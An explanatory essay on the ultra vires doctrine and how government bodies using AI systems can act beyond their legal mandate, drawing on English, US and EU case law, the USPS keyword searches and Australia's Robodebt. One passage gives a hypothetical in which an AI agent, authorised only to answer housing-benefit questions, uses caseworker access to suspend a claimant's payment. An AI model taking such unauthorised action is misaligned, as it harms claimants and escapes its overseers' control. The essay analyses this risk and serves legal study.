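# The ultra vires doctrine and keeping government AI systems within their mandate

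## What does it mean to act outside a mandate?

Ultra vires is Latin for "beyond the powers". In public law, it describes an act that a public body does without legal authority or outside the limits of its authority. A private person may generally do whatever the law does not forbid, but a ministry, a council or a police force generally needs a law that permits what it does, even when it hands part of the work to software.

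A public body's mandate is the tasks, powers and limits that the law gives it. The body can in turn give a mandate to a system it uses, limiting the system to certain records, a particular kind of case and specific steps. How much it can authorize the system to do depends on its own mandate.

### The chain of delegation

Most public powers come from a legislature. An enabling statute is an act that creates a public body or gives it a power. Britain's Ivory Act 2018, for example, lets the government make regulations about exceptions to the ban on dealing in ivory. No minister can handle every file, so officials decide in the minister's name. English law allows this under the Carltona doctrine, named after a 1943 case, which holds that a power a statute gives to a minister extends by implication to a properly authorised officer of the department. The officer may then use an AI system for some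 or all of the work.

Each delegation in this chain can narrow the authority passed down but cannot enlarge it. If a statute lets a minister fine a company up to £10,000, the minister cannot authorise an official to impose £20,000, because the minister never had that power. Otherwise, delegating a task could remove any limit parliament had set. A software contract does not add authority either, whatever the product can do.

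Sometimes an official or body cannot delegate even the authority it holds, because the statute requires a particular person to decide. It is less settled whether authority can be delegated to software. In *AI and Public Law*, Sales (2025) warned against assuming that the Carltona doctrine, or a statutory permission to delegate to another human, covers an automated system. Legislators mostly did not have automation in mind when they wrote the statutes. A body that wants to automate a decision should therefore first ask whether it has the power to do so. Sales gave the warning in a lecture, which does not bind courts, but he sits on the UK Supreme Court, so government lawyers have reason to take it seriously.

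Many powers carry discretion, the legal power to choose between outcomes after weighing the circumstances of the case. A statute gives an official discretion if it says the official "may" grant a licence, but not if it requires the official to pay a pension to everyone over 67. A legal challenge can succeed even when the discretion looks limitless. The foreword to the Treasury Solicitor's *The Judge Over Your Shoulder* (2006), a guide for British civil servants, illustrates this by reprinting the opening of the 1987 first edition, in which an official grants licences on whatever conditions the minister "thinks fit".

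English councils may dispose of their land however they wish. In 2012 Blackpool's council refused to consider a new tenancy for a law firm in a building it owned, because the firm had represented people who had tripped and hurt themselves in claims against the council. The High Court held in 2014 that the council had used its power over land to punish the firm, and that parliament had never granted the power for that purpose. The Government Legal Department's *The Judge Over Your Shoulder* (2022) explains that such an act is ultra vires even if its purpose is in the public interest.

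The firm won through judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. The judge in Blackpool had to rule on the council's reason for refusing, not on the firm's merits as a tenant. A court that finds a decision unlawful will usually quash it, which removes its legal effect, and send the matter back to the public body. The body may then be able to reach the same result lawfully, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review*. Improper purpose is only one of several tests courts use for excess of power.

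A mandate can also be limited in time. A sunset clause ends a law, body or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. For example, a statute might let police fly camera drones over football grounds only until the end of 2028.

### Scope creep

Public bodies usually leave their mandate through scope creep, the gradual extension of a body, power or system beyond the purpose it was approved for. This can happen when the nearest body with staff takes on a new demand, or when a team with spare capacity and a new tool looks for ways to use them, and the body's tasks are worded loosely enough to allow it. Some of this growth is lawful. English courts accept that a body may do what is reasonably incidental to its purpose, so a power to hold a public hearing includes a power to hire the hall. But each step can look incidental to the one before, even as the body moves further from its original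 purpose.

The US Postal Inspection Service, the law enforcement arm of the American post, moved a long way towards acting outside its mandate in under three years. Its inspectors may investigate crimes connected with the mail and the Postal Service, but they need an agreement with the Attorney General to enforce other laws. In October 2018 its unit for the dark web, the part of the internet that users can reach only with special anonymising software, became the Internet Covert Operations Program. The program had the wider task of supporting all covert operations online, and it began to offer facial recognition and social media monitoring. In early 2021 its analysts were using a tool that constantly scanned public websites for chosen keywords. For two months, one of the tool's ten search profiles contained words such as "protest", "attack" and "destroy", but no term linked to the post.

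In *U.S. Postal Inspection Service's Online Analytical Support Activities* (2022), an audit requested by a congressional committee, the USPS Office of Inspector General concluded that those searches exceeded the service's legal authority. Of 70 reports on general threats, 18 stated no postal connection, and 17 of those concerned protests. The auditors also sampled 434 requests for help from inspectors and found that 122 stated no postal connection. They could not confirm that the work on these requests was authorised, which is weaker than finding that it was unauthorised. Managers later gave reasonable explanations for 113 of them, though without documents. The auditors attributed the problems to management's failure to involve the service's own lawyers in designing the programme or its procedures.

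Managers rejected the finding on the keyword searches. They argued that the purpose of a search needs a postal connection but the search terms do not. The programme manager had deliberately left out postal terms, to catch threats broadly and check later whether any concerned the post. The inspector general replied that nobody had recorded the purpose, and that an automated search of this type consists only of its keywords. The inspector general's argument seems stronger, at least where software does the searching, because the limit would exclude nothing if a search were lawful whenever someone might later find a postal connection in the results.

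Technology is another cause, because data and software are easy to reuse. The EU's data protection supervisor observed in its annual report for 2006 that once a database exists, access to it spreads to more authorities and other purposes, as The Register reported in *Euro Data watchdog warns of database creep* (2007). This happened to Eurodac, the EU's database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, when a 2013 regulation opened it to national police forces and to Europol, the EU's police agency. New uses can also come from connecting previously separate systems. *Function creep and privacy*, a Dutch study, defines function creep to include both this and adding functions to a single system.

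Scholars call this function creep, and for years they used the term without defining it. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative" change in what a data-processing system is properly there to do, which is open to dispute for that reason. People often call large changes to a system innovation. Koops argues that creep differs because the system starts doing a different kind of thing without the people involved sufficiently acknowledging it. Each step looks like a small extension of the last, so the debate that a new system would have provoked never takes place.

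By this test Eurodac is a doubtful case, since the EU changed the rules by open legislation and critics objected at the time. It also shows that function creep, in the loose sense of new uses for old data, need not be ultra vires, because the legislature can widen the mandate to cover those uses. By contrast, the European Court of Justice ruled against Germany's use of its central register of foreign nationals to fight crime, because Germany kept no comparable register of its own citizens. The court accepted the register as far as the residence rules needed its data.

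In an essay, the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, objects to treating creep as an exception. It argues that repurposing is normal because designers build algorithmic systems for others to extend. This fits with Koops's account better than the essay suggests, because for Koops the problem is that nobody recognises and discusses the change. If AI Now is right about how often systems change, a body that checks its legal authority only when it buys a system checks too early to catch later changes.

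### Four kinds of system

People use the word "AI" for very different machines, so it is a poor guide to how a system might leave its mandate. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into five classes according to what each lets officials, auditors and citizens do. Two of the five are forms of predictive scoring and can be combined for questions of legal power, which leaves four groups.

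In rule-based automation, people write the rules in code. Florida, Texas and California have used such platforms to determine eligibility for benefits, and the platforms' failures typically came from incorrectly coded rules. A lawyer and a programmer can in principle compare the code with the statute, although thousands of interacting rules may be too many to check in practice. Reading a rule also does not reveal all its effects. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit after six months of continuous unemployment, which may discriminate against women who took maternity leave.

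Predictive scoring derives its rules from past data. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, for example, uses a statistical model trained on old child welfare records to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Auditors can inspect this model and see which facts raise a score. Even experts cannot usefully inspect more complex models, such as deep neural networks, so they have to test the system's behaviour from outside. This matters for a mandate because an official who cannot find out which criteria a system applies has trouble establishing that the law allows those criteria.

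A language model is trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then perform many tasks from plain-language instructions. Usually an outside company trains it, so the public body controls neither the training data nor the design. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which ran on models of this type, was supposed to help business owners with local rules. It wrongly told them that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. US officials have used ChatGPT, another such system, in cancelling public grants. A language model will also generate an explanation of its output on request, but the explanation may not match how the output was actually produced.

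An AI agent chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as querying records or sending notices, without a person approving each one. Most agents are language models with access to other software. Estonia is rebuilding Bürokratt, once a hand-coded chatbot, so that it can fetch information from across the state's databases to deal with a citizen's query. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that supervisors need to watch and interrupt an agent while it works, not just check its final answer.

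Systems of the same type can differ in how much they decide. An automated decision has legal or practical effect without a person deciding the individual case. Decision support is output that an official is meant to consider before it takes effect. French tax authorities use image recognition on aerial photographs to find undeclared swimming pools, and the system only suggests which taxpayers to examine more closely. In contrast, software at Michigan's unemployment agency treated any discrepancy in the data as evidence of illegal conduct and triggered a finding against the claimant by default. It falsely accused more than 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015, according to Ng (2025), in *Technology and Public Law*, and in a 2017 settlement the agency agreed to stop using the automated functions without human review.

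A system needs more than a person somewhere in the process to count as decision support. Lawyers distinguish a human "in the loop", who takes an active part in each decision, from one "over the loop", who supervises the system but not individual cases. Sales thinks legal power may not be a significant issue when a human is in the loop. It becomes one when the human moves over the loop or out of it. An official who approves every score without reading the file is formally in the loop but takes no active part in the decisions.

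### Four ways of leaving a mandate

An AI system has no legal powers of its own, so when it goes outside its mandate, the government body using it acts ultra vires. This can happen in four ways.

Perhaps nobody had the power to use the system for that decision. If a statute requires a named officer to decide whether a person poses a danger to the community, and a system decides instead, the officer's power has not been validly delegated. The decision can be unlawful even if it is accurate. The agency itself may also lack the power, as in the postal searches, where in the inspector general's view the service had no authority to pass to an analyst or a search tool.

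The system may apply criteria that the law does not contain. A decision can be ultra vires because the decision-maker considered something irrelevant, as Sales notes, or ignored something the statute made relevant. In Blackpool, the irrelevant factor was a law firm's record of suing the council, which the council cited in its reasons. A scoring model trained on a decade of such refusals might learn the same pattern without anyone writing it down. Hand-written rules can fail in this way too, as when Australia's Robodebt scheme raised welfare debts by a method that had no proper legal basis.

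The law or the system may change so that the two no longer match. For example, Parliament might amend a benefit rule in April while the code still applies the old one in June. Or the statute might stay the same while the department connects a new database or the supplier replaces the language model behind a chatbot. Most scope creep happens this way, because the original approval was sound and nobody thinks of the latest update as a new decision that needs authority.

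An agent may take actions that nobody authorised it to take. Suppose a department gives an agent the task of answering questions about housing benefit and lets it open claimants' files to do so. The agent notices an inconsistency in one file, infers that the claim is invalid and sends a notice suspending payment. Its login allows this because whoever set up the account gave it a caseworker's access. The department may have the power to suspend the claim, but it authorised the agent only to answer questions.

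## How do courts decide that an agency has exceeded its powers?

When a claimant argues that a public body acted ultra vires, the court finds the source of the power, interprets its limits and checks whether the action falls within them. The US Supreme Court followed these steps in February 2026, when it ruled on President Trump's emergency tariffs.

### Source, limits and act

In 2025 the American President declared two national emergencies, one over drug smuggling and one over trade deficits, and imposed tariffs in response to both. Every trading partner faced a rate of at least 10%, and at one point the total on most Chinese goods reached 145%. Small businesses and twelve states sued. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and a tariff is a tax, so the government needed a statute that authorized the tariffs. It conceded that the President has no peacetime power to impose tariffs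 without Congress, and it relied only on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977.

Under that act, a President who has declared an emergency may "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. The U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that those words do not cover tariffs. The act lists nine things the President may do, from investigating to prohibiting, and mentions neither tariffs nor duties. The government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. It accepted, for instance, that the Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate share trading but not tax it. The act also covers exports, which the constitution forbids anyone to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the act unconstitutional. In the act's almost fifty years, no earlier president had used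 it to impose a tariff.

The government argued that a President who may block imports entirely must be able to take the milder step of imposing tariffs on them. The court replied that a tariff differs in kind from a ban because it raises revenue. The two may have the same effect on an importer who cannot afford the tariff, but the Constitution leaves it to Congress to decide how the government raises money.

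Comparing the act with the limits was easy in this case because everyone agreed that the orders imposed tariffs. It is harder when the parties disagree about what the public body did. In judicial review, English judges do not ordinarily hear witnesses or order disclosure of documents. They rely instead on the body's duty of candour, which Sales describes as a duty to explain all the relevant facts fully. In another lecture, *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, Sales (2025) pointed out that officials who cannot explain how their software reached a result will have trouble meeting that duty.

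A body can also exceed a power it does have by using it when the statute's conditions aren't met. After losing its emergency tariffs, the government defended a new 10% tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs of up to 15% for up to 150 days when the country has serious balance-of-payments problems. On 7 May 2026 the Court of International Trade, which hears American customs disputes, held two to one that this tariff was also unlawful, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Court of International Trade Holds Section 122 Tariffs Unlawful* (2026). The President's proclamation had cited trade and current account deficits, and the majority held that these are not "balance-of-payments deficits" as the statute uses the term.

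The dissenting judge objected that the government no longer publishes the summary measures on which the majority's reading depends, according to Skadden's *US Trade Court Strikes Down Section 122 Tariffs* (2026). If so, a President might never be able to show that the condition is met, and it would be odd for Congress to grant a power that nobody can use. The government appealed the next day. In June the appeals court let it keep collecting the tariff while the case continued, ABC News reported in *Appeals court says U.S. government can keep collecting 10% tariffs for now* (2026).

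The emergency act still gives the President considerable power over imports. Law360's *Trade Court Fine With Trump Ending De Minimis Tariff Break* reports that the trade court upheld his decision under the act to end duty-free treatment of low-value goods. Courts decide whether a particular action exceeds the powers a statute grants, so they must compare each new action with the statute separately.

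### The English grounds of review

English courts have sorted the ways an agency can exceed its powers into grounds of review, which overlap a good deal. Other Commonwealth countries inherited these grounds, and Australia wrote most of them into its Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977.

In the plainest cases, the public body had no power to do the thing at all. Fulham's council in London had a statutory power to provide wash-houses, where people could wash their own clothes. When it started a laundry that did the washing for them, a court held in 1921 that this was a different business and outside its powers. The statute had authorised a particular means of meeting a public need, so the council could not use a different one, even if it arguably served the same need.

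A public body acts for an improper purpose when it uses a power it has for a reason the statute does not allow. For example, Blackpool refused to consider a tenancy for the law firm that had acted against it. The leading English case is *Padfield* (1968). Dairy farmers in the south-east complained about the price a milk marketing board paid them, and the minister refused to refer their complaint to a committee of investigation. The statute seemed to leave the choice to him. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that he had to use his discretion to promote the policy of the act. He could not refuse a referral to avoid the embarrassment of a finding he would have to act on.

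The Supreme Court of Canada reasoned similarly in 1959. Quebec's premier had caused a restaurant's liquor licence to be cancelled because its owner, Frank Roncarelli, kept posting bail for fellow Jehovah's Witnesses. The power to cancel licences "at its discretion" belonged to the liquor commission, and it did not extend to punishing a man for something unrelated to selling alcohol.

A closely related ground is what the decision-maker took into account. In the 1990s Somerset's county council banned deer hunting on land it owned, after a debate that was mostly about cruelty. It held the land under a power to manage it for the benefit of the area. The High Court quashed the ban, and in 1995 the Court of Appeal dismissed the council's appeal because councillors had never asked themselves whether the ban would benefit the area. One appeal judge divided considerations into those the statute requires,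 those it forbids and those the decision-maker may weigh or ignore. Most arguments about relevance concern the last group, where courts rarely interfere.

Fettering of discretion means applying a fixed rule where the law requires an agency to consider each case individually. In *British Oxygen* (1970), a ministry that gave grants for industrial equipment had decided to pay nothing for items costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, and received no grant for them. The Lords ruled against the company, holding that an authority dealing with a great many applications may adopt a policy, even one precise enough to look like a rule, provided it will listen to anyone with something new to say. The ministry had listened to British Oxygen before refusing.

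This ground matters a great deal for automation. A program that rejects every application under £25 does what the ministry's policy did at far lower cost, but there may be nobody to hear an unusual case and depart from the policy. Sales lists overly rigid and mechanical decisions among the main risks of automated systems, especially simple algorithms. A department can probably avoid fettering its discretion by sending unusual cases to an official, as long as that official is free to disagree with the program and applicants know how to reach one. The rule against fettering does not apply where the statute leaves no discretion.

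The remaining ground is unlawful delegation. A body must generally exercise its powers itself unless the law lets it delegate them. In 1953 the Court of Appeal held that London's dock labour board could not let its port manager suspend dockers, because the scheme had given disciplinary powers to the board. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the American federal judge McMahon likewise held that a mass cancellation of grants was ultra vires because officials with no statutory authority had made the decisions.

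The Carltona principle allows officials to make decisions on a minister's behalf. It comes from a wartime case in which the government requisitioned Carltona's food factory under an order signed by an official. The company objected that the people named in the regulations had never considered the matter themselves. Lord Greene replied that the official's decision counted in law as the minister's own, and that the minister was accountable to Parliament for it, including for choosing an unsuitable official.

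The principle does not apply where the statute or the seriousness of the power requires the minister to decide personally. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that a 1973 order detaining Gerry Adams, later the leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin, had always been invalid because a junior minister had made it and the law required the Secretary of State's own decision. No one had to show that the Secretary of State would have decided differently.

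### How errors of law became excess of power

English judicial review began as a way to keep lower courts within their jurisdiction, meaning the matters they had authority to decide, and judges later applied it to administrators. Because of this history, courts long held that a tribunal with authority to hear a case stayed within its jurisdiction even if it misread the law. A higher court could correct the mistake only in limited circumstances, chiefly when it was apparent from the tribunal's written record.

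*Anisminic* (1969) largely ended that distinction. Anisminic was a British mining company that lost its property in Egypt after the Suez crisis of 1956. Egypt later paid Britain compensation for such losses, and the Foreign Compensation Commission distributed it. The rules required an applicant, and any "successor in title", to be British. The commission rejected Anisminic's claim because it treated the Egyptian organisation that had taken over the property as the company's successor.

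The House of Lords held by three votes to two that the commission had misread its rules, under which a successor's nationality did not matter if the original owner was the applicant. That misreading alone would once have been an error within jurisdiction. But the majority reasoned that it had led the commission to ask a question it had no authority to ask and to refuse the claim on a ground it had no right to consider. The commission's decision therefore did not legally count as a decision, so the statutory clause shielding its decisions from the courts did not apply.

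Almost any misreading of a statute can be described as answering the wrong question. In 1992 the House of Lords accepted in *Page*, a case about a dismissed university lecturer, that in general any error of law that affects a public body's decision makes the decision ultra vires. The two dissenters in *Anisminic* had reason to worry that little would be left for the commission to decide conclusively. Courts still mostly leave alone a public body's judgment on the facts and the merits.

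Some other Commonwealth courts did not follow the English approach. Australian judges still distinguish jurisdictional errors from other errors, although they have widened the first category. Since *Vavilov* (2019), Canadian courts presume that they should uphold an agency's reading of its own statute if it is reasonable. A Canadian agency can therefore sometimes stay within its powers on a reading that an English court would reject.

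### Parliament's intention or the common law?

Once ultra vires covered so much, English scholars began to dispute whether it explained what the courts were doing. William Wade and Christopher Forsyth defended the traditional view that, because Parliament is supreme, judges may quash an act done under a statute only on the ground that Parliament never authorised it. On this view, a minister who uses a power unfairly exceeds it because Parliament did not intend him to use it that way.

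Critics, among them Paul Craig, Dawn Oliver and the judge John Laws, thought this was a fiction. Most statutes contain nothing on fair hearings or fettering, and few members of parliament ever thought about either. Judges made those standards over several centuries, and the critics saw the common law as their true basis. The critics could also point out that courts review some powers that no statute granted, and that Parliament's intention cannot set the limits of a power it did not give. In 1984 the Lords accepted that they could review a decision taken under the royal prerogative, the powers that remain with the Crown. In 1986 the Court of Appeal reviewed the Takeover Panel, a City body that then had no statutory powers.

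Forsyth replied that, under the common law theory, a judge who forbids an act Parliament has impliedly allowed is overruling Parliament. Mark Elliott offered a compromise in which Parliament legislates knowing that courts will hold officials to rule-of-law standards, and so intends courts to do this, but leaves judges to work out the details.

Judges tend not to choose between the common law and statutory interpretation as the basis for judicial review. Sales describes the principles of review as the product of both the common law and a way of reading statutes "infused with common law values". The choice rarely changes the result when a body acts under a statute, but it would matter if Parliament tried to remove a ground of review, because on the traditional theory it plainly could.

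### Review of American agencies

American claimants usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It allows people harmed by an agency to sue, and it requires courts to set aside action that exceeds the agency's statutory authority or is arbitrary, unconstitutional or taken without a required procedure. American courts treat much of what English lawyers call relevance as a question of arbitrariness. In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court said that an agency acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. The act does not apply to the President, so claimants have to challenge presidential orders by other routes.

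For forty years under *Chevron* (1984), courts gave an agency some say in interpreting the limits of its own power. A court first asked whether Congress had clearly settled the question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any reasonable reading the agency offered, even if the judges would have read it differently.

On 28 June 2024, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* and held that judges must use their own independent judgment on whether an agency has acted within its authority (SCOTUSblog, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*). The case concerned a fisheries agency that made herring boat owners pay the wages of the observers they had to carry. The statute allowed the agency to require observers but did not clearly specify who should pay for them on those boats. An agency's view still deserves respect, and the court said that executive views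 may "inform the judgment of the Judiciary" but do not supersede it (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, 2024).

Justice Kagan objected in dissent that many statutory ambiguities are really technical questions. One of her examples was when a chain of amino acids counts as a protein, which a drug regulator is better placed to answer than a judge. The majority replied that courts can consider an agency's expertise without being bound by its view. It also accepted that when Congress uses a word such as "appropriate", Congress may be giving the agency discretion. The court then determines the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned sensibly within them.

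When an agency claims very large powers, the Supreme Court has gone further and required clear authorisation from Congress, under what is known as the major questions doctrine. The court used the doctrine or its reasoning to block a vaccine requirement for 84 million workers, based on a power to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions", and the cancellation of $430 billion of student debt, based on a power to "waive or modify" loan rules. The wording in both cases could be read the government's way, but the majority thought it unlikely that Congress would have granted so much power in those words.

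The justices in the tariff case disagreed about whether the court needs the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice Roberts applied it, observing that the government's projections for the tariffs, including a $4 trillion cut in the deficit, far exceeded the sums in earlier cases. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result by ordinary interpretation and thought the doctrine unnecessary. Gorsuch replied that they had read equally broad words generously when agencies claimed power over vaccines, evictions and student debt. He thought they were in effect applying the doctrine when they appealed to context and common sense.

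Gorsuch also answered the charge that the doctrine is a recent invention. In 1786 the Court of King's Bench held that a company of cutlers, which could make bylaws for its members, could not confiscate defective forks without express authority from Parliament. In 1841 an English court held that the manager of a mine could not borrow on the owner's credit, even in an emergency, because nobody had expressly authorised him to. These cases support his claim that the requirement of clear words for unusual powers is old, but they help less with deciding which powers are unusual. The modern court considers cost, novelty and political importance, which judges can weigh very differently. An agency that buys software to sort its files will seldom trigger the doctrine, even if the software greatly affects the people whose files it sorts.

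His more practical argument was that a court's mistake is harder to correct when it wrongly reads a power into a statute than when it wrongly reads one out. Congress can supply a missing power by passing a clearer statute, but a President who has gained a power can veto any attempt to take it back.

American courts can in principle ask whether Congress was allowed to grant the power. Under a test from *J.W. Hampton* (1928), also a tariff case, Congress may leave decisions to the executive if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The statute in that case let the President adjust duties to equalise production costs at home and abroad, and the Supreme Court thought this guidance enough. The court struck down delegations on this basis twice in 1935, both in the National Industrial Recovery Act, but has otherwise accepted very loose wording. In *Consumers' Research* (2025) it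 upheld the charges that fund telephone and internet services for poor and rural customers, while noting that more guidance is needed when an action affects the whole economy. The test has therefore influenced decisions mostly indirectly, by giving judges a reason to read broad grants narrowly.

### Ultra vires claims outside the statutes

In America "ultra vires" also refers to a kind of lawsuit that is far narrower than the general idea. Before 1946 people often had no statute under which to sue an agency, so courts let them seek an order stopping action that no law authorised. In 1902, for example, a school of "magnetic healing" won such a case against a postmaster who was withholding its mail.

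In *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958), the Supreme Court still allowed this claim after the Administrative Procedure Act became law. The National Labor Relations Board had put professional and other employees into a single bargaining unit without letting the professionals vote on it, although its statute expressly forbade that. The professionals had no ordinary way to appeal. The Court let them sue because the board had used a power that Congress had "specifically withheld".

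In 2025 the court stressed that an ultra vires claim covers very little. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had licensed a company to store spent nuclear fuel in West Texas. Texas and Fasken, a local cattle and oil business, argued that the commission had no power to license private storage away from a reactor. The relevant statute let only a "party" to the licensing proceeding appeal. Texas had only commented on a draft environmental report, and the commission had refused Fasken's request to join. Texas and Fasken therefore argued that they could bring an ultra vires claim without being parties.

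In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Texas and Fasken by six votes to three. It held that an ultra vires claim is available only when an agency acts entirely in excess of its powers and contrary to a specific prohibition in a statute, so an arguable misreading of the law is not enough. The claim is also unavailable if Congress has provided another adequate route to court or has closed off every other route. The court borrowed a lower court's description of such a claim as a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game. Texas and Fasken had only presented an ordinary argument about statutory authority as an ultra vires claim. They could also have gone to court over a refusal to let them join the agency's proceeding, as Fasken had done unsuccessfully.

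Courts have good reason to be this strict. Congress sets deadlines and decides who may appeal, and those rules would mean little if a claimant could escape them by calling an error ultra vires. The drawback is that a court can leave undecided whether an agency had the power to act. Here, the majority expressly declined to decide whether the commission had authority to grant the licence, while the three dissenters thought it had none. Farah (2025), in *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions*, reported that at least two legal experts expected the ruling to restrict challenges to executive action more widely.

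Eight months later the court decided the tariff case without applying this test, probably because a trade statute already let the importers sue. Challengers without such a statute now have to point to a specific prohibition. That will be difficult if they object to an agency's use of software under a statute written before the software existed, since Congress is unlikely to have prohibited something it had not imagined.

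### Conferral and delegation in the European Union

Under the principle of conferral, the European Union may act only where the member states have given it competence in the treaties. All other powers remain with the member states. The European Court of Justice can annul EU acts for lack of competence or for misuse of powers, which resembles the English ground of improper purpose. In 2000 it annulled a directive that banned most tobacco advertising. The EU had relied on its power to improve the internal market, but the court found that banning advertising on posters, parasols and ashtrays did not help trade between member states.

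EU law is stricter than American law on delegating power to agencies, at least on paper. The rule comes from *Meroni* (1958). The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let two private bodies run a scheme for subsidising scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, refused to pay what they demanded. The court held that the High Authority could not delegate wider powers than it had itself. It could delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use a court could check against objective criteria, but not a wide discretion, because that would transfer the choices, and responsibility for them, to the delegate.

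Taken literally, this would make most modern regulation by EU agencies impossible. The test came when the EU let its securities regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority, restrict short selling, in which traders sell borrowed shares hoping to buy them back more cheaply. Britain argued that the regulator would be making economic policy. In January 2014 the court rejected the challenge. The regulator could act only if a threat to the markets or to financial stability had effects across borders and national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. It had to consult other bodies first, and its measures were temporary. The court thought these conditions were precise enough for judges to review.

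Britain's argument had some merit, because somebody has to judge whether short selling threatens financial stability, and reasonable economists will disagree. The judgment is best read as replacing a ban on agency discretion with a test of how tightly the law limits it. *Meroni* still has some force, however, and can require an institution with its own authority to adopt a difficult choice that a delegate has prepared. In a 2024 ruling on the rescue of a Spanish bank, the court relied on it to hold that a decision by the EU's bank resolution board took legal effect only once the Commission had endorsed its discretionary parts.

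### Do broad statutes leave anything to enforce?

A court can only hold an agency to limits it can find, and legislatures often write very few. Since 1934, for example, the US Federal Communications Commission has had to license broadcasters as the "public interest, convenience, or necessity" requires. It is hard to name a licensing decision that those words clearly forbid. If a statute allows almost anything, comparing an agency's action with the statute's limits achieves little, and a court that finds limits anyway may be inventing them.

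*Padfield* partly helps, since even a power without stated limits has a purpose. But that purpose can be as vague as the power, and the claimant has to prove the body's actual purpose. Blackpool's council lost because it had given its reason. A body that gives no reasons is safer from challenge, and so perhaps is one whose decisions come from a model nobody can interpret. Sales notes that such systems are hard to reconcile with the requirement to use powers for proper purposes, because it is difficult to discover why they produced a result.

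American courts also refuse to read general statutory words as granting powers of great economic and political significance, a rule known as the major questions doctrine. English courts similarly refuse to let general words override fundamental rights. In *Simms* (1999) the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary's wide powers over prison visits did not allow a blanket ban on prisoners giving interviews to journalists when the prisoners wanted help to challenge their convictions. The objection has more force against the many ordinary decisions that neither rule covers, including most of the work that governments are automating.

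Fettering and delegation are better grounds for challenging the use of AI under a broadly worded power, because the broad wording strengthens them. A statute that gives an official a wide choice usually requires a person to make that choice, with an open mind and in the individual case. If a department lets a program apply one rule to everyone, the claimant can cite the breadth of the power to argue that the department acted unlawfully. Winning may not help the claimant much, since an official can reconsider the case properly and lawfully refuse again.

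## How have automated systems taken governments outside the law?

Blackpool council's misuse of its power over land wronged one law firm, but a public body that builds a legal error into software repeats it in every case the software handles. Australia did this to more than 400,000 people through a debt collection scheme known as Robodebt.

### Robodebt and the averaged fortnight

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits every fortnight. Recipients had to report their earnings for each fortnight, and their payment fell as their earnings rose. The Department of Human Services, which made the payments, also received yearly income figures from the tax office. If a person's yearly figure was higher than the total of their fortnightly reports, they might have been overpaid. Officials used to investigate these mismatches by asking the person or their employer for payslips. This was slow,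 and the department handled only about 20,000 cases a year.

In 2015 the department began a pilot that cut out most of the investigation, and from mid-2016 software ran the process. People received letters asking them to confirm or correct their income online, sometimes for jobs they had left years before. If they did not reply, or could not supply the details, the software divided the tax figure evenly among the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result. By the end of 2016 the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week.

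A simplified example shows how this could create a false debt. Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar the recipient earns above $100 in that fortnight. A woman works for the first 13 fortnights of the year, earns $2,000 in each and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights and receives $500 in each, for a total of $6,500. She has reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

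Her tax record shows $26,000 for the year. The software divides this by 26 and assigns her an income of $1,000 a fortnight, including the fortnights when she had no work. Someone who earns $1,000 a fortnight is entitled to only $50, because 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = 50. The software calculates her entitlement as 13 × $50, or $650, and bills her for the remaining $5,850.

The bill would have been correct if she had earned $1,000 every fortnight. Her tax record would look the same in that case, so no one can tell from the record alone whether she owes the money. Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady earnings but goes wrong for casual workers and people who move between work and benefits, and many claimants are in these groups.

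The law did not allow the department to do this. Under the Social Security Act 1991, a person's payment for a fortnight depended on their income in that fortnight, and a debt arose only if they had received more than they were due. To claim a debt, the department needed evidence of what the person had earned in particular fortnights. A yearly average does not show this, and nothing in the act let the department assume that someone who failed to answer a letter had earned the same amount every fortnight.

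In effect, the scheme made people disprove debts that the department should have had to prove. The chance to supply payslips first does little to justify this, because failing to find a payslip from six years ago is not evidence that a person earned more. Nor does it help the department much that its officials had averaged incomes in some manual cases for years, since an agency does not acquire a power by using it for a long time.

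### Who knew about Robodebt

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that calculating debts from averaged income would not be consistent with the welfare legislation, for which the department was responsible. The social services minister, Scott Morrison, received a briefing in early 2015 that said the plan would need a change in the law. The proposal that then went to cabinet did not mention averaging and said that no new law was necessary. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, later found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had changed. Morrison, who was prime minister by the time the scheme ended, rejected the finding.

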